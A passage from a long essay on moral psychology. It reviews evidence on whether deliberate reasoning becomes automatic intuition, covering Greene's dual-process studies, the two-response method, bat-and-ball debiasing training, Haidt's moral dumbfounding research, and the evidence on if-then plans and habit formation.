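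Greene also divided the students by how often they gave cost-benefit answers. Without the digit task, those who gave them often were quicker to approve than to refuse, and the others were quicker to refuse. The digit task slowed cost-benefit answers in both groups, so even the students who favoured these answers still needed attention to give them. Those students may have become fast through long practice at weighing consequences, or they may equally have felt little reluctance in the first place. Nobody asked them about their past, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

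Later experiments have mostly failed to show that less deliberation means fewer cost-benefit answers. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports two large ones. In the first, 1,102 people gave cost-benefit answers 48.6% of the time under time pressure and 45.3% of the time after a compulsory delay. The second, with 311 people, also found no significant difference between answers given with and without a memory task. Samples this large should have revealed any important effect. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) found the reverse of Greene's prediction in dilemmas about acting, where a heavy load made people more likely to choose the cost-benefit answer. The load made no difference in dilemmas about failing to act.

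There is also evidence for Greene's view. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) reports a link between reasoning and cost-benefit answers across eight studies. Reasoning may lead people to these answers, or people who like to reason may also differ in other ways that explain the link. However, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

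Quinlan and Cohen go further and argue that the account cannot be tested, because researchers infer the kind of reasoning from the answer. A person might refuse to push after thinking about rights for an hour, or approve by pressing a key at random. When five professional philosophers examined a set of dilemmas adapted from Greene's, they judged that fewer than half offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option. The objection to these labels is fair, but "untestable" seems too strong, because Quinlan and Cohen themselves report that the theory's predictions about speed and frequency have often failed.

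### Asking the same person twice

All of these experiments compare groups or conditions, so they can't show what a particular person would have answered before she started to think. Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced the two-response method in 2011 to capture that first answer. The participant first memorises a pattern of dots or crosses in a small grid. She then reads a problem and must give the first answer that comes to mind before a deadline, while still holding the pattern in memory. After picking the pattern out from several others, she sees the problem again and can take as long as she likes to give a second answer.

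The deadline and the memory task are meant to minimize deliberation in the first answer. A person who changes her answer the second time probably did so because she deliberated, while a person who gives the same answer both times did not need to deliberate to reach it.

In *The intuitive greater good*, Bago and De Neys (2018) used this method on moral dilemmas in four studies. According to Quinlan and Cohen, participants gave the cost-benefit answer both times in about 74% of cases. In about 11%, they refused first and changed to the cost-benefit answer after thinking, the sequence that deliberate correction should produce. In another 10%, they refused both times. So in 87.5% of the cases where participants ended with the cost-benefit answer, they had also given it first.

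Deliberation changed some answers, usually in the direction Greene would expect. People who first refused changed their minds about half the time, whereas those who began with the cost-benefit answer rarely abandoned it. But switches from refusal account for only about one in eight of the final cost-benefit answers, so people do not usually reach that answer this way.

The exact share is only a rough guide. Participants in the large time-pressure experiment gave the cost-benefit answer in slightly under half of all cases, so Bago and De Neys presumably used dilemmas that made this answer easier to reach. People may also dislike contradicting an answer they gave a few seconds earlier, in which case the method would understate what deliberation can do. Neither point explains how so many people could give the cost-benefit answer under time pressure while remembering a pattern of dots.

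People who refuse to do harm to save lives also seem to notice the other side of the dilemma quickly. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, found that these people sensed the conflict between the harm and the lives saved even while holding other information in memory. This suggests that a dilemma often prompts two intuitions at once, and that the stronger one decides the first answer. People may then use their thinking time to weigh the two, or to find reasons for their first answer.

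Greene has since moved some way towards this view. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he wrote that the theory gets much right but needs revision, and that psychologists may have to drop the idea that either answer comes to mind sooner. The theory would then still claim that the two answers have different sources, but no longer that one comes first and is then open to correction.

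This is encouraging evidence that a principle can work without deliberation. Many people have the verdict of "save the greater number" ready within seconds, even though applying the principle seems to require reasoning. Some may have argued about such cases years ago and kept the conclusion, which would make it an educated intuition. Others may simply see that five is more than one. Bago and De Neys's participants had formed their intuitions before the study, so their answers are consistent with either explanation.

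### Teaching people a new intuition

To find out whether an explanation can produce an intuition, one has to start with people who don't yet have it. Wim De Neys, Esther Boissin and their colleagues have done this with logical rather than moral problems, choosing ones that most people get wrong. Their favourite is about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

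Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, gave people roughly that explanation, without an equation or a shortcut. In their second study, 47 people tried three such problems and read an explanation after each, while 43 others tried the same problems without explanations. Before and after, everyone used the two-response method to solve problems of the same type with new objects and numbers, such as pens and pencils in an office. They had eight seconds to type the first answer.

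| Correct answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, first answer | 8.3% | 54.0% |
| Trained, second answer | 15.3% | 62.5% |
| Untrained, first answer | 5.2% | 11.3% |
| Untrained, second answer | 6.4% | 12.1% |

The trained group improved almost as much on the first answer as on the second. After the training, both answers were right in 52% of cases. In only about 10% was the first answer wrong and the second right, which is the pattern to expect if the explanation had only taught people to catch their mistake. An earlier study that used one fewer explanation found a smaller effect: first answers improved by 30 percentage points in the trained group and 12 in the other group.

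Boissin and colleagues tested whether participants had learned the principle or only a trick, since halving the tempting answer always solves the standard problem. They included easy versions in which the tempting answer was correct and halving it would have been a mistake, and people still got nearly all of those right. They also asked about a bat and two balls that cost $2.60 together, where the bat costs $2 more than the two balls. The tempting answer for one ball is 60 cents, halving gives 30, and the correct answer is 15. The accuracy of first answers to these problems rose by 23 points with training and by 6 without. If anything, the people who started halving more often were those the training had not helped.

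It is less certain that the trained people had stopped deliberating. Someone who had just read the solution three times might manage a quick calculation in eight seconds, even while remembering a pattern of crosses. Boissin and colleagues note that people usually need more than 30 seconds to solve the problem correctly, far longer than the deadline, but those times come from people without that training. The results are good evidence that answering correctly had become fast and fairly undemanding. They can't show that it was unintentional, since the participants were trying to solve the problem, or that it was hard to stop.

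About a third of the trained group still gave wrong answers after the training, but they were less sure of their first answers. Before the training, their confidence in a wrong first answer was about 5 points lower than their confidence in a right answer to an easy version. Afterwards, it was about 30 points lower. Such doubt could prompt a person to stop and think, but most of it had gone by the time they gave their second answer, which was still wrong.

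Two months later, 34 of the 47 trained people came back. Their first answers were correct 40% of the time, down from 58% straight after the training. Their second answers were correct 52% of the time, down from 66% after the training but up from 12% before they saw any explanation. Much of the effect therefore lasted two months, though the lesson was only a few paragraphs long.

The training helped only with a narrow range of problems. It did not improve answers to a question about what place a runner is in after overtaking the runner in second place (the answer is second, though many people say first), or to a question about how long 40 carpenters need to make 40 chairs if four carpenters make four chairs in four hours. Even on simple sums about knives and forks, people improved no more with training than without it.

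This fits neither theory of practice very neatly. Stored answers like those Logan described would not have helped with new numbers, so people must have learned something general. But they learned it from three examples, whereas Logan's participants practised for weeks and still had to start again with new letters. The explanation probably added little to what people knew. Any adult who went to school has met the arithmetic, so people only had to see that this kind of problem calls for it. Once they saw that, they could recognise the next problem with the same structure, but the problems about runners and carpenters had a different structure.

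The approach also works for some other errors. In *Debiasing System 1* (2023), Boissin and others trained people on two of them. One is judging from a description that someone is an engineer while ignoring that nearly everyone in the group is a nurse. The other is thinking that a woman is more likely to be both a bank clerk and a feminist than to be a bank clerk. First answers improved on both, and the improvement lasted at least two months. In *Boosting debiasing*, 120 adults trained on these two errors and the bat-and-ball problem. Two sessions within a week helped nearly all of them, including people who had not improved after one. Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues, in *Adieu Bias*, extended the training to 147 French speakers.

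*Can we train better medical intuition?* (Franiatte, De Neys and Boissin, June 2026) proposes using the method with doctors, who often have to judge under time pressure. *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school* (Petrova, 2026) describes a related study of school students, which suggests that something similar happens without a special lesson. The students relied heavily on slow thinking to solve logical puzzles before their correct intuitions matured.

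### From puzzles to people, and from verdicts to acts

These experiments come close to providing the evidence missing from the dilemma studies, because people who lacked an intuition had it after reading a reason for it. A moral version might teach people a principle, such as when one may break a promise, and test their first answers to new cases before and after the lesson.

Training people on moral dilemmas by explaining the answer would face a difficulty that the bat-and-ball problem does not. Anyone who adds a 10-cent ball to a $1.10 bat gets $1.20, sees that the tempting answer is wrong, and has no motive to defend it. A short calculation can't show someone whether she may push a man off a bridge. She may also have strong feelings about it, and an explanation may only teach her to overrule them, just as people who know that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal still see them as unequal.

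Even a successful moral version would measure what people say, not what they do. Dries Bostyn and colleagues compared the two in a 2018 experiment that Quinlan and Cohen describe. They showed some participants an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The five would receive a painful but harmless shock in 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button to divert it to the single mouse. Other participants only read about the situation. Of those who read about it, 34% said they would not press the button, but only 16% of those in front of the cages did not press it. Participants had also filled in questionnaires beforehand, including one about hypothetical dilemmas, and their answers did not predict what they did with the mice.

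A person's answer to a trolley problem seems to be a poor guide to her behaviour, even in a situation built to resemble it. However, shocking a mouse is very different from killing a person, and one experiment cannot establish how large the gap between answers and behaviour usually is. Participants all had 20 seconds to decide and no second task, so the experiment also cannot distinguish those who pressed the button without thinking from those who had to talk themselves into it.

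## Moral dumbfounding and the claim that reasoning follows judgment

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) argued that people usually reach a moral judgment by intuition and look for reasons afterwards, mostly to persuade others. On his account, if someone refuses to push a man off a footbridge and gives a reason, that reason is probably not why she refused. If he is right, people seldom reason from a moral rule to a verdict, so there would be little reasoning for practice to turn into habit.

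Haidt's critics reply that an intuition may come from earlier reasoning that has since become automatic. Both sides accept that most moral judgments are quick and effortless, but they disagree about how those judgments became so.

### Six links

Haidt's theory, the social intuitionist model, has six links, which he illustrates partly with gossip. For example, a friend might tell Maya how badly a man called Robert has treated her.

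1. Maya feels at once that Robert behaved badly (intuitive judgment).
2. She searches for arguments to support what she already thinks (post hoc reasoning).
3. She puts those arguments to someone else. If they work, Haidt thinks, they do so by triggering a new intuition in the listener, and their logic matters little (reasoned persuasion).
4. The mere fact that her friend condemns Robert makes Maya more inclined to condemn him (social persuasion).
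5. Maya works out by logic that Robert did nothing wrong, and overrides her first reaction (reasoned judgment).
6. She imagines the quarrel from Robert's side and feels some sympathy for him, which gives her two intuitions to choose between (private reflection).

Haidt thinks the first four links account for most moral judgment. In his model, a person's reasoning mostly affects other people's judgments. He expects people to reason their way to a verdict only when their intuition is weak and they have attention to spare, or to reflect privately when their intuitions conflict. He makes an exception for philosophers, who are trained to follow an argument to disturbing conclusions. When people do reason their way past a strong intuition, he expects them to end up with a "dual attitude", stating one verdict while still feeling the other.

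Haidt claims only that moral reasoning is "rarely the direct cause" of moral judgment, so a few counterexamples would not refute him. His critics have to show that people often reason their way to moral conclusions. He is describing how people judge, not recommending it. He offered the model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact because much of his evidence came from research on other topics.

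### Why Haidt doubts that reasoning causes judgment

Haidt gives four reasons for his view. The first is that people evaluate quickly: they start within a quarter of a second of seeing something, and their impression of a stranger after five seconds of watching is almost the same as the one they form at leisure. Haidt and Thalia Wheatley also changed moral judgments directly, by hypnotising suggestible people to feel a pang of disgust at either "take" or "often". Participants then judged six mildly disgusting stories that contained one word or the other, and condemned people more harshly in the stories that contained their own word. The word had no moral relevance, so the feeling must have caused the extra condemnation. But the stories were already mildly disgusting, so the result is weaker evidence that feelings decide the verdict than that they make it harsher.

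Haidt also argues that people reason about morality like lawyers defending a client. In a 1979 experiment, students with strong opinions about the death penalty read research on both sides. They accepted the findings that supported their views and scrutinised the others. Haidt thinks people can reason impartially if they have time, want to be accurate, and have no prior view to defend and nobody to please. Interviews about invented dilemmas come close to meeting these conditions, so he suspects they make people look more thoughtful than they are when they gossip or argue.

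People also explain their own behaviour wrongly. In a 1966 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave participants electric shocks. Some first took a placebo pill that supposedly caused palpitations and other symptoms of being shocked. They tolerated four times as much shock as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for their symptoms, but only a quarter of them said they had blamed it. One instead suggested that building radios as a teenager might have made electric shocks familiar.

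Haidt infers that people who have to justify a moral judgment choose from the reasons their culture accepts. Research on children supports this. Young children often say that an act is wrong because you get punished for it, but that can't be the rule they use, because they also say that hitting would be wrong even if nobody punished it.

In *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, the psychologist Cordelia Fine (2006) objects to applying the findings about shocks to moral judgment. She points out that people invent explanations when they have no access to what caused their behaviour. Someone who did reason their way to a moral judgment would presumably be right about their reasons. Treating their explanation as an invention already assumes that they reached the judgment some other way.

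Haidt's last argument is that conduct depends more on emotion than on reasoning. A 1980 review by Augusto Blasi found that people who reason better about moral problems also behave somewhat better, but intelligence might explain both. Psychopaths know the rules and understand the harm they do, but don't care about it. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the emotional region discussed earlier, still know moral rules and social conventions but make disastrous decisions in their own lives. These cases are good evidence that knowing a moral rule is not enough to make someone follow it, but weaker evidence about people with normal emotions, whose reasoning may still affect what they do.

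### The story of Julie and Mark

The most famous evidence for Haidt's view uses a short story about a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, who are travelling together in France. One night they decide that it would be interesting to have sex. Julie is on the pill, and Mark also uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and they keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. Researchers ask participants whether it was OK for them to do this.

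Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, presented this story to about 30 students at the University of Virginia, along with a story about cannibalism and a standard dilemma about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife. An interviewer asked for a verdict and reasons, then played devil's advocate. For the Julie and Mark story, the main counterarguments were that nobody had come to harm and that an act is not wrong just because it is disgusting.

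Only 20% of the students said at first that Julie and Mark's behaviour was OK, and 32% said so by the end. Those who objected often mentioned inbreeding and then remembered that the pair had used contraception, or they predicted emotional harm, which the story rules out. Many eventually said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". The students defended their verdicts about the stolen drug better.

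Björklund and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, defined as the "stubborn and puzzled" maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons. If the students had condemned the siblings because of inbreeding or emotional harm, they should have changed their minds when those reasons failed. Since most did not, Haidt concludes that their judgment had never depended on those reasons.

The study is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion because it tested only 30 students and never went through peer review. McHugh (2018) adds, in the doctoral thesis *"It's wrong but I can't explain why!"*, that the original report does not state how many participants were dumbfounded. The 68% who still objected at the end could include people who still had a reason that the interviewer never answered.

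### Whether participants had reasons after all

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that participants had reasons for their judgments but that the interview had discouraged them from giving those reasons. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average). They did not believe that the sex would leave the relationship undamaged (25) or have no bad consequences for the siblings and the people close to them (20). Readers may therefore not believe that nobody gets hurt, even when a story stipulates it.

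Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students in much the same way as the original study. The 21 who disapproved could choose reasons from a list, mostly about harm, and add their own. The interviewer then reminded them of the precautions and told them that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody who heard this changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons people chose fell from two to about 0.3. During the interview, 15 of the 21 endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong.

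By the original study's standards, most of them were dumbfounded. Yet when the interviewer asked what they believed, all 21 said they could not accept that the act would have no bad consequences. Royzman and colleagues pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them. Most explained that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

In a third study, 53 students filled in surveys several weeks apart. This time Royzman and colleagues counted people as lacking reasons only if they believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen people met both conditions, and four of them had disapproved of Julie and Mark. In interviews, one of the four withdrew her verdict and another gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable. A third said he had only meant to report what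 society thinks. The fourth continued to disapprove and could not or would not resolve the contradiction, so Royzman and colleagues put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53.

The study does not establish that dumbfounding is as rare as this figure suggests. Of the 53 students, 39 could not count as dumbfounded whatever they said about the siblings, and another ten had no disapproval to defend. The remaining four are too few for an estimate. The two teams also disagree about what counts as a reason. Björklund and colleagues treat "it's just wrong" as a sign that someone has run out of reasons, while Royzman and colleagues treat it as a short way of saying that the act breaks a moral rule.

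People can also have a reason for a judgment without having based the judgment on it. In the third study, people who doubted that the siblings' relationship would survive were much more likely to disapprove, and this doubt predicted disapproval better than disgust did. But Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that people who find an act wrong may then infer that it must do harm. Haidt had made the same point about abortion. Its opponents tend to believe that life begins at conception, and this belief could be the cause of their opposition or a result of it. Royzman and colleagues have therefore weakened the best-known evidence for Haidt's view without showing that reasons come before judgments.

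Cillian McHugh and his colleagues have since found dumbfounding in larger experiments, though much less of it than the original 68% might suggest. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann et al., 2017), they moved the task from an interview to a computer, which removes some of the social pressure. They counted 20% of a student sample and 16% of an online sample as dumbfounded. The rates rose to 32% and 24% when they also counted written answers such as "it's just wrong".

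In his thesis, McHugh also tested the claim that people reach these verdicts by applying unspoken principles. Participants did not reliably state the principles that might have justified their judgments, and they did not apply them consistently across contexts. Someone who condemns incest because it might cause harm should object to other acts that carry a similar risk. If she doesn't, the principle probably did not produce her verdict, although people can also apply a principle badly. McHugh then tried in seven studies to make dumbfounding more or less common, for instance by giving people a second task or helping them find reasons. The effects were weak, so it remains unclear why some people cannot give reasons and others can.

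### When reasons change a verdict

Dumbfounding experiments test whether people abandon a verdict when they lose their reasons for it. In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene used the story of Julie and Mark to test whether people also abandon a verdict when they receive reasons against it. They gave participants either a strong or a weak argument defending the siblings and varied how long participants had to think about it. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only when people had extra time to reflect.

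This is hard to explain if people only defend their first reaction, because the quality of the argument should then make little difference. It is less clear whether it contradicts Haidt, because the participants were given the argument, and his model allows one person's reasons to change another's intuitions. They needed extra time, which suggests that they did more than react to the argument, but the experiment can't show how often people test their own views against such arguments when nobody supplies them.

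Reasons often have little effect on a moral decision someone has already made. In experiments that Matthew Stanley and colleagues published in 2018, people decided what to do in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. People who read only opposing reasons changed their decision slightly more often than those who read only supporting ones. Most people kept their first decision whatever they read, and they rated the reasons supporting it as better.

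These participants behaved much like Haidt's lawyers. However, they had committed to a verdict before they saw any reasons, and they reconsidered it within minutes. People may be more open to a reason if they meet it before they have a verdict to defend, or if they think about it for years.

### Intuitions with a history of reasoning

Haidt's critics have mostly concentrated on what happens before a judgment, sometimes long before. Their argument has two premises:

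1. People make most moral judgments automatically.
2. Automatic judgments can be products of earlier reasoning.

A judgment can therefore be automatic now even though reasoning helped to produce it. The argument is valid, and Haidt accepts the first premise. There is good evidence for the second premise outside morality. For example, people who read an explanation of the bat-and-ball problem often got the next one right at the first attempt. The critics differ in how they support the second premise for moral judgments.

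*The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions* (Pizarro and Bloom, 2003) describes two ways people shape their intuitions in advance. One is to change how they interpret a situation. A teacher who is angry that a student missed an exam will feel sympathy on learning of a death in the student's family. In a 1990 experiment, people who were told to watch films of factory accidents in a detached, analytical way showed less physical distress than viewers who were only told what the films were about.

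The other way is to choose what one is exposed to. A dieter can stay out of the ice cream aisle, and a person who wants to feel less prejudice against a group can take a course taught by one of its members. People can also use this control for worse ends. In one experiment, participants who expected to be asked to help the person in a film preferred an objective version to an emotional one that might have aroused their sympathy.

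These examples show that people have some control over their automatic reactions, but not all of them involve moral reasoning, since the teacher only learned a new fact. Pizarro and Bloom give a more relevant example in a footnote, suggesting that someone who has once thought through the morality of stem cell research may answer later questions about it automatically. That person would be like Logan's participants, who eventually remembered the sums they had once worked out. Their suggestion is also a reply to Haidt's claim that deliberation is rare, since thinking about an issue once may be enough to affect every later judgment about it.

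Pizarro and Bloom add that many people take moral stands against their own community, such as the gentiles who rescued Jews in Nazi Germany, or children who become vegetarians in families that eat meat. Such people can't simply be copying those around them. But a child may give up meat because she feels sorry for animals, and find arguments for her choice later.

Fine relies on experiments about how people judge members of stereotyped groups, including some in which people stopped an automatic reaction before it became a judgment. In one, participants listened to an elderly woman called Hilda describe herself while they switched off a light bulb every time it came on. Those who expected to work with Hilda for a cash prize judged her in less stereotyped terms but were slower to switch off the bulb. Seeing her accurately apparently took attention, so they had not just made the automatic judgment.

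Other experiments suggest that this effort can become unnecessary. Margo Monteith and Corrine Voils had people with little prejudice rate jokes, some of them racist, while doing either a more distracting or a less distracting task. Some participants had admitted that they tended to react to certain groups in ways they thought they should not. These people rated the racist jokes more favourably when they were more distracted. Participants who had reported no such conflict disliked the racist jokes just as much either way, and Fine suggests that their unprejudiced reaction may have become automatic.

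Their reaction seems to have been efficient, but nobody knows how they acquired it. They may have worked for years to overcome a prejudice, or they may never have had one, just as Carla counted change aloud long before her training. Fine calls the evidence preliminary.

A study of dieting that she cites is slightly better in this respect, because people seldom diet without deciding to. Successful dieters, but not unsuccessful ones, recognised words such as "slim" faster after a word such as "cake" was flashed too briefly for them to notice. A goal that people repeatedly choose may come to mind automatically when something threatens it. But dieting may also be easier for people who already thought of the goal readily.

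Hanno Sauer (2014) makes the strongest claim of the three, that reasoning helps to form moral intuitions and also maintains and corrects them. *Educated Intuitions* begins with a case that seems to favour his opponents, because it shows that people can have a good reason for a reaction that reasoning did not produce. In the eleventh century, Venetians were outraged by a Greek princess who ate with a small golden fork. Europeans later came to find it disgusting to eat from a shared bowl, and they justified this with hygiene only after their feelings had changed.

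Sauer's main evidence that reasoning produces such reactions is Paxton's experiment with Julie and Mark. Alexander says that this study, like some others, may only show people setting their intuitions aside. Sauer also cites a study by Matthew Feinberg and colleagues, but its stated aim was to show how people override their intuitions about the siblings. The rest of his evidence comes largely from research into other kinds of intuition, and Alexander doubts that these all depend on the same mental processes.

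The two-response method could help settle this. Researchers could use it to test people on Julie and Mark, give them the strong argument and time to consider it, and test them again a few weeks later. If their slow answers changed but their first answers did not, they would have learned to set the intuition aside. A change in their first answers, especially about a similar story they had not read before, would be much better evidence that the argument had changed the intuition itself.

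### Levy's objection

The philosopher Neil Levy raised a different problem for Fine. Suppose someone notices that she judges women unfairly, decides that this is wrong, and practices judging them fairly until she does it without trying. Fine would count her new reaction as a product of reasoning. Levy objects that her decision that the unfairness was wrong is also a moral judgment, and Haidt can say that she made it by intuition and justified it afterwards. She would then have used one intuition to correct another, and her judgments would be no more rational than before.

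Levy thinks we can better defend reason by looking beyond the individual. A community produces moral knowledge through argument, much as it produces other knowledge, and most people receive it from others. Someone may therefore hold a well-reasoned view without having done the reasoning themselves. This is close to Haidt's idea that arguments work mainly between people, though Levy is more optimistic about what arguments achieve.

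His objection is a good one if the question is whether moral judgments are rational, but it matters less to whether deliberate rule-following becomes automatic. The woman in the example may have adopted her rule because of a gut feeling, but she then applied it deliberately, against her own inclinations, until she no longer had to. Her effort would still be part of why she now judges fairly, even if she could never have defended the rule.

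### From possible to common

The educated-intuition argument establishes only a possibility, because its second premise is that automatic judgments *can* come from reasoning. Haidt never denied that this sometimes happens. To show that it is common, his critics need evidence about how people acquire their moral intuitions.

Haidt thinks that some intuitions are partly innate, and that children develop them by taking part in the customs of their culture, especially with friends their own age. He cites a study of Japanese children who spent a few years in California. Those who lived there between the ages of 9 and 15 came to feel about friendship much as Americans do. Children who arrived later could state the American norms, but the norms never became automatic or felt obviously right to them.

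The older arrivals had declarative knowledge of a rule and years to use it, but still did not come to follow it automatically, so we can't assume that such knowledge leads to automatic rule-following. But they may not have wanted to adopt American norms, and a person who practises a rule because she believes in it might be more likely to come to follow it automatically.

Haidt himself expects practice to change how people think about moral problems if it is part of their daily life. He praises schools that Lawrence Kohlberg helped set up in the 1970s, where students made and enforced the rules and had the same vote as their teachers. He suggests that after years of this, students might automatically tend to look at a problem from several sides. This would be a habit of deliberating, but they would have acquired it more from daily life at the school than from reasoning alone.

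To decide between the two accounts, a study would have to follow people for years, starting before they had a settled view on some issue, such as whether to eat meat. Researchers would periodically record each person's quick answer under time pressure, their considered answer, how much they had thought about the issue, and what their friends believed. If reasoning educates intuition, the considered answer should change before the quick one, leaving the person for a while with Haidt's dual attitude. If Haidt is right, the quick answer should usually change before the person's reasons do, or follow a change in their friends' views. The researchers could also ask a random half of the participants to work through arguments on the issue, since people who choose to think about it may differ from those who don't. They would need to repeat the study with many ordinary moral questions to find out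 how common educated intuitions are.

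## If-then plans and training against prejudice

It is hard to tell whether a person's existing moral intuition came from her own reasoning. Psychologists can avoid this difficulty by trying to create an automatic response and then checking whether it appears. Some ask people to make plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". Others treat prejudice as a bad habit and teach people to break it.

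### Deciding in advance

A mother wants to hear both sides before she settles a quarrel between her children, but when one breaks out she usually scolds whoever is nearest. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer would call her aim a goal intention. He recommends adding an implementation intention, which states when she will act and how: "If one child complains about the other, then I will ask the other what happened."

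In *If-then planning*, Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer (2021) describe two ways such a plan may work. First, the situation in the if-part comes to mind more readily, so the person is more likely to notice it. People pay attention to a planned cue even when it distracts them from their current task. Second, the plan links the cue to the act, so noticing the cue starts the act and the person does not have to decide again. Gollwitzer calls this strategic automaticity, because the person deliberates when making the plan and can then respond automatically. Some of Logan and Klapp's participants likewise needed only one session of memorising to answer automatically.

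Chou's *Implementation Intentions*, a guide for product designers, describes two experiments that tested how automatic planned responses are. In 2001, Veronika Brandstätter and her colleagues gave people a demanding second task. Those with a plan responded to their cue faster than those with only a goal, and did no worse on the second task, so the planned response seems to need little attention. In 2009, Ute Bayer and her colleagues flashed the cue too briefly for anyone to see. The cue still sped up people's preparation for the planned response, which suggests that they did not have to decide to start.

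However, people can stop a planned response when it loses them money. Bieleke and colleagues describe three experiments in which 240 students matched coloured cards as fast as they could. One correct card always appeared before the others, so choosing it was quickest, but doing so turned out to have a drawback. When the drawback was hearing white noise, students with only a goal chose the card 74% of the time in the first quarter of the experiment and 60% in the last, while those with a plan hardly changed (72% and 70%). When choosing the card lost them money, students with a plan went from 72% to 31%, a steeper drop than in the other group. People apparently kept to their plan despite an annoyance but gave it up to avoid a loss. This limits how useful such plans are for moral rules, which often require people to give something up.

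### How much plans help

In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 independent tests of if-then plans and found an average effect on goal achievement of d = 0.65. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a d of 0.65 means the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one.

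*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025; first online in 2024) is a much larger meta-analysis, covering 642 tests. It reports effects from 0.27 to 0.66 for different kinds of outcome, including thoughts, feelings and behaviour. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* gives the overall average as 0.36 and the figure for behaviour as 0.27, the bottom of that range. An effect of 0.27 puts the average person with a plan ahead of about 61% of people without one.

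Even these figures may be too high, because experiments that find an effect are more likely to be published. One correction for this bias left the overall average almost unchanged at 0.35, but a stricter one reduced it to 0.15, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.22. The two corrections make different assumptions about the missing studies, so the true size of the effect is uncertain. Plans probably help on average, though by much less than the 2006 estimate.

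Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when people strongly wanted to reach the goal, rehearsed the plan, and put it in an if-then format. According to Chou, the average effect was 0.45 for rehearsed plans and 0.33 for unrehearsed ones, and 0.43 for if-then plans and 0.29 for plans in other formats. But in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026) note that most of the if-then studies took place in laboratories, with researchers supplying the plan. Some of the larger effect may therefore come from the laboratory setting rather than the if-then wording.

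Results outside the laboratory vary widely. The Behavioral Scientist describes a study of 114 women due for cervical screening. Of those who planned when, where and how to make the appointment, 92% attended within three months, compared with 69% of the others. Most of these women already wanted to go. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, callers helped some of 287,228 registered Democrats make a plan for voting. Turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to get these calls and 42.9% among those assigned to get none, although the callers never reached many people in the first group.

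Voting and screening are single acts, but people have to follow most moral rules repeatedly. *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* reports a trial of a repeated behaviour, in which some of 877 gym members chose the days and times when they would exercise over the next two weeks. Planning did not help them. Melum and Martiny-Huenger would not count these as if-then plans, because a planned time gives the person nothing specific to notice. They require a cue the person can perceive, an act she can carry out at once, and an explicit link between the two. In 12 comparisons that used these stricter plans, with 2,399 adults in total, people with a plan reported eating about 0.29 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day than people without one. Plans may therefore help with repeated behaviour too, but the effect is small and the evidence is self-reported.

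If-then plans also help children. Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, found an average effect of 0.31 across 42 studies, with larger effects for younger children. Plans may therefore be most helpful to people who have the most trouble controlling themselves.

### Repeating an act until it becomes a habit

A plan can work the first time its cue appears, but a habit develops more slowly, as a person repeats an act in the same setting. In the best-known study of how long this takes, Phillippa Lally and her colleagues (2010) asked 96 volunteers to choose something to eat, drink or do once a day after the same event, such as breakfast. For 12 weeks the volunteers reported whether they had done it and how automatic it felt.

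Their ratings rose quickly at first and then levelled off, much like the practice curve. The median time to come within 5% of the plateau was 66 days, and individual times ranged from 18 to 254 days. Missing one day made little difference. But Lally's curve fit only 39 of the volunteers well, and because the study lasted 84 days, she had to extrapolate the longest times. In 2024, Ben Singh and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of health habits and found similar medians of 59 to 66 days, with individual times from 4 to 335 days.

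These studies measured how automatic the act felt to the person doing it. Lally did not give her volunteers a second task or time their responses, so her results cannot show how much attention the act still needed. People may also rate an act as automatic simply because they do it often. Her volunteers chose a cue and an act in advance, which is in effect an if-then plan, so the 66 days are an estimate of how long repetition takes to make an act feel automatic when a person already has a plan. Drinking a glass of water after breakfast involves little temptation and doesn't affect anyone else's interests, so a moral habit could well take longer.

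### Prejudice as a habit

The psychologist Patricia Devine described prejudice as a habit. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Empowering people to break the prejudice habit*, children meet stereotypes so often that these become default ways of thinking about other people. Someone may later sincerely reject a stereotype and still have it come to mind. Devine thinks people can break this habit if they want to, notice when it operates, and make an effort to respond differently.

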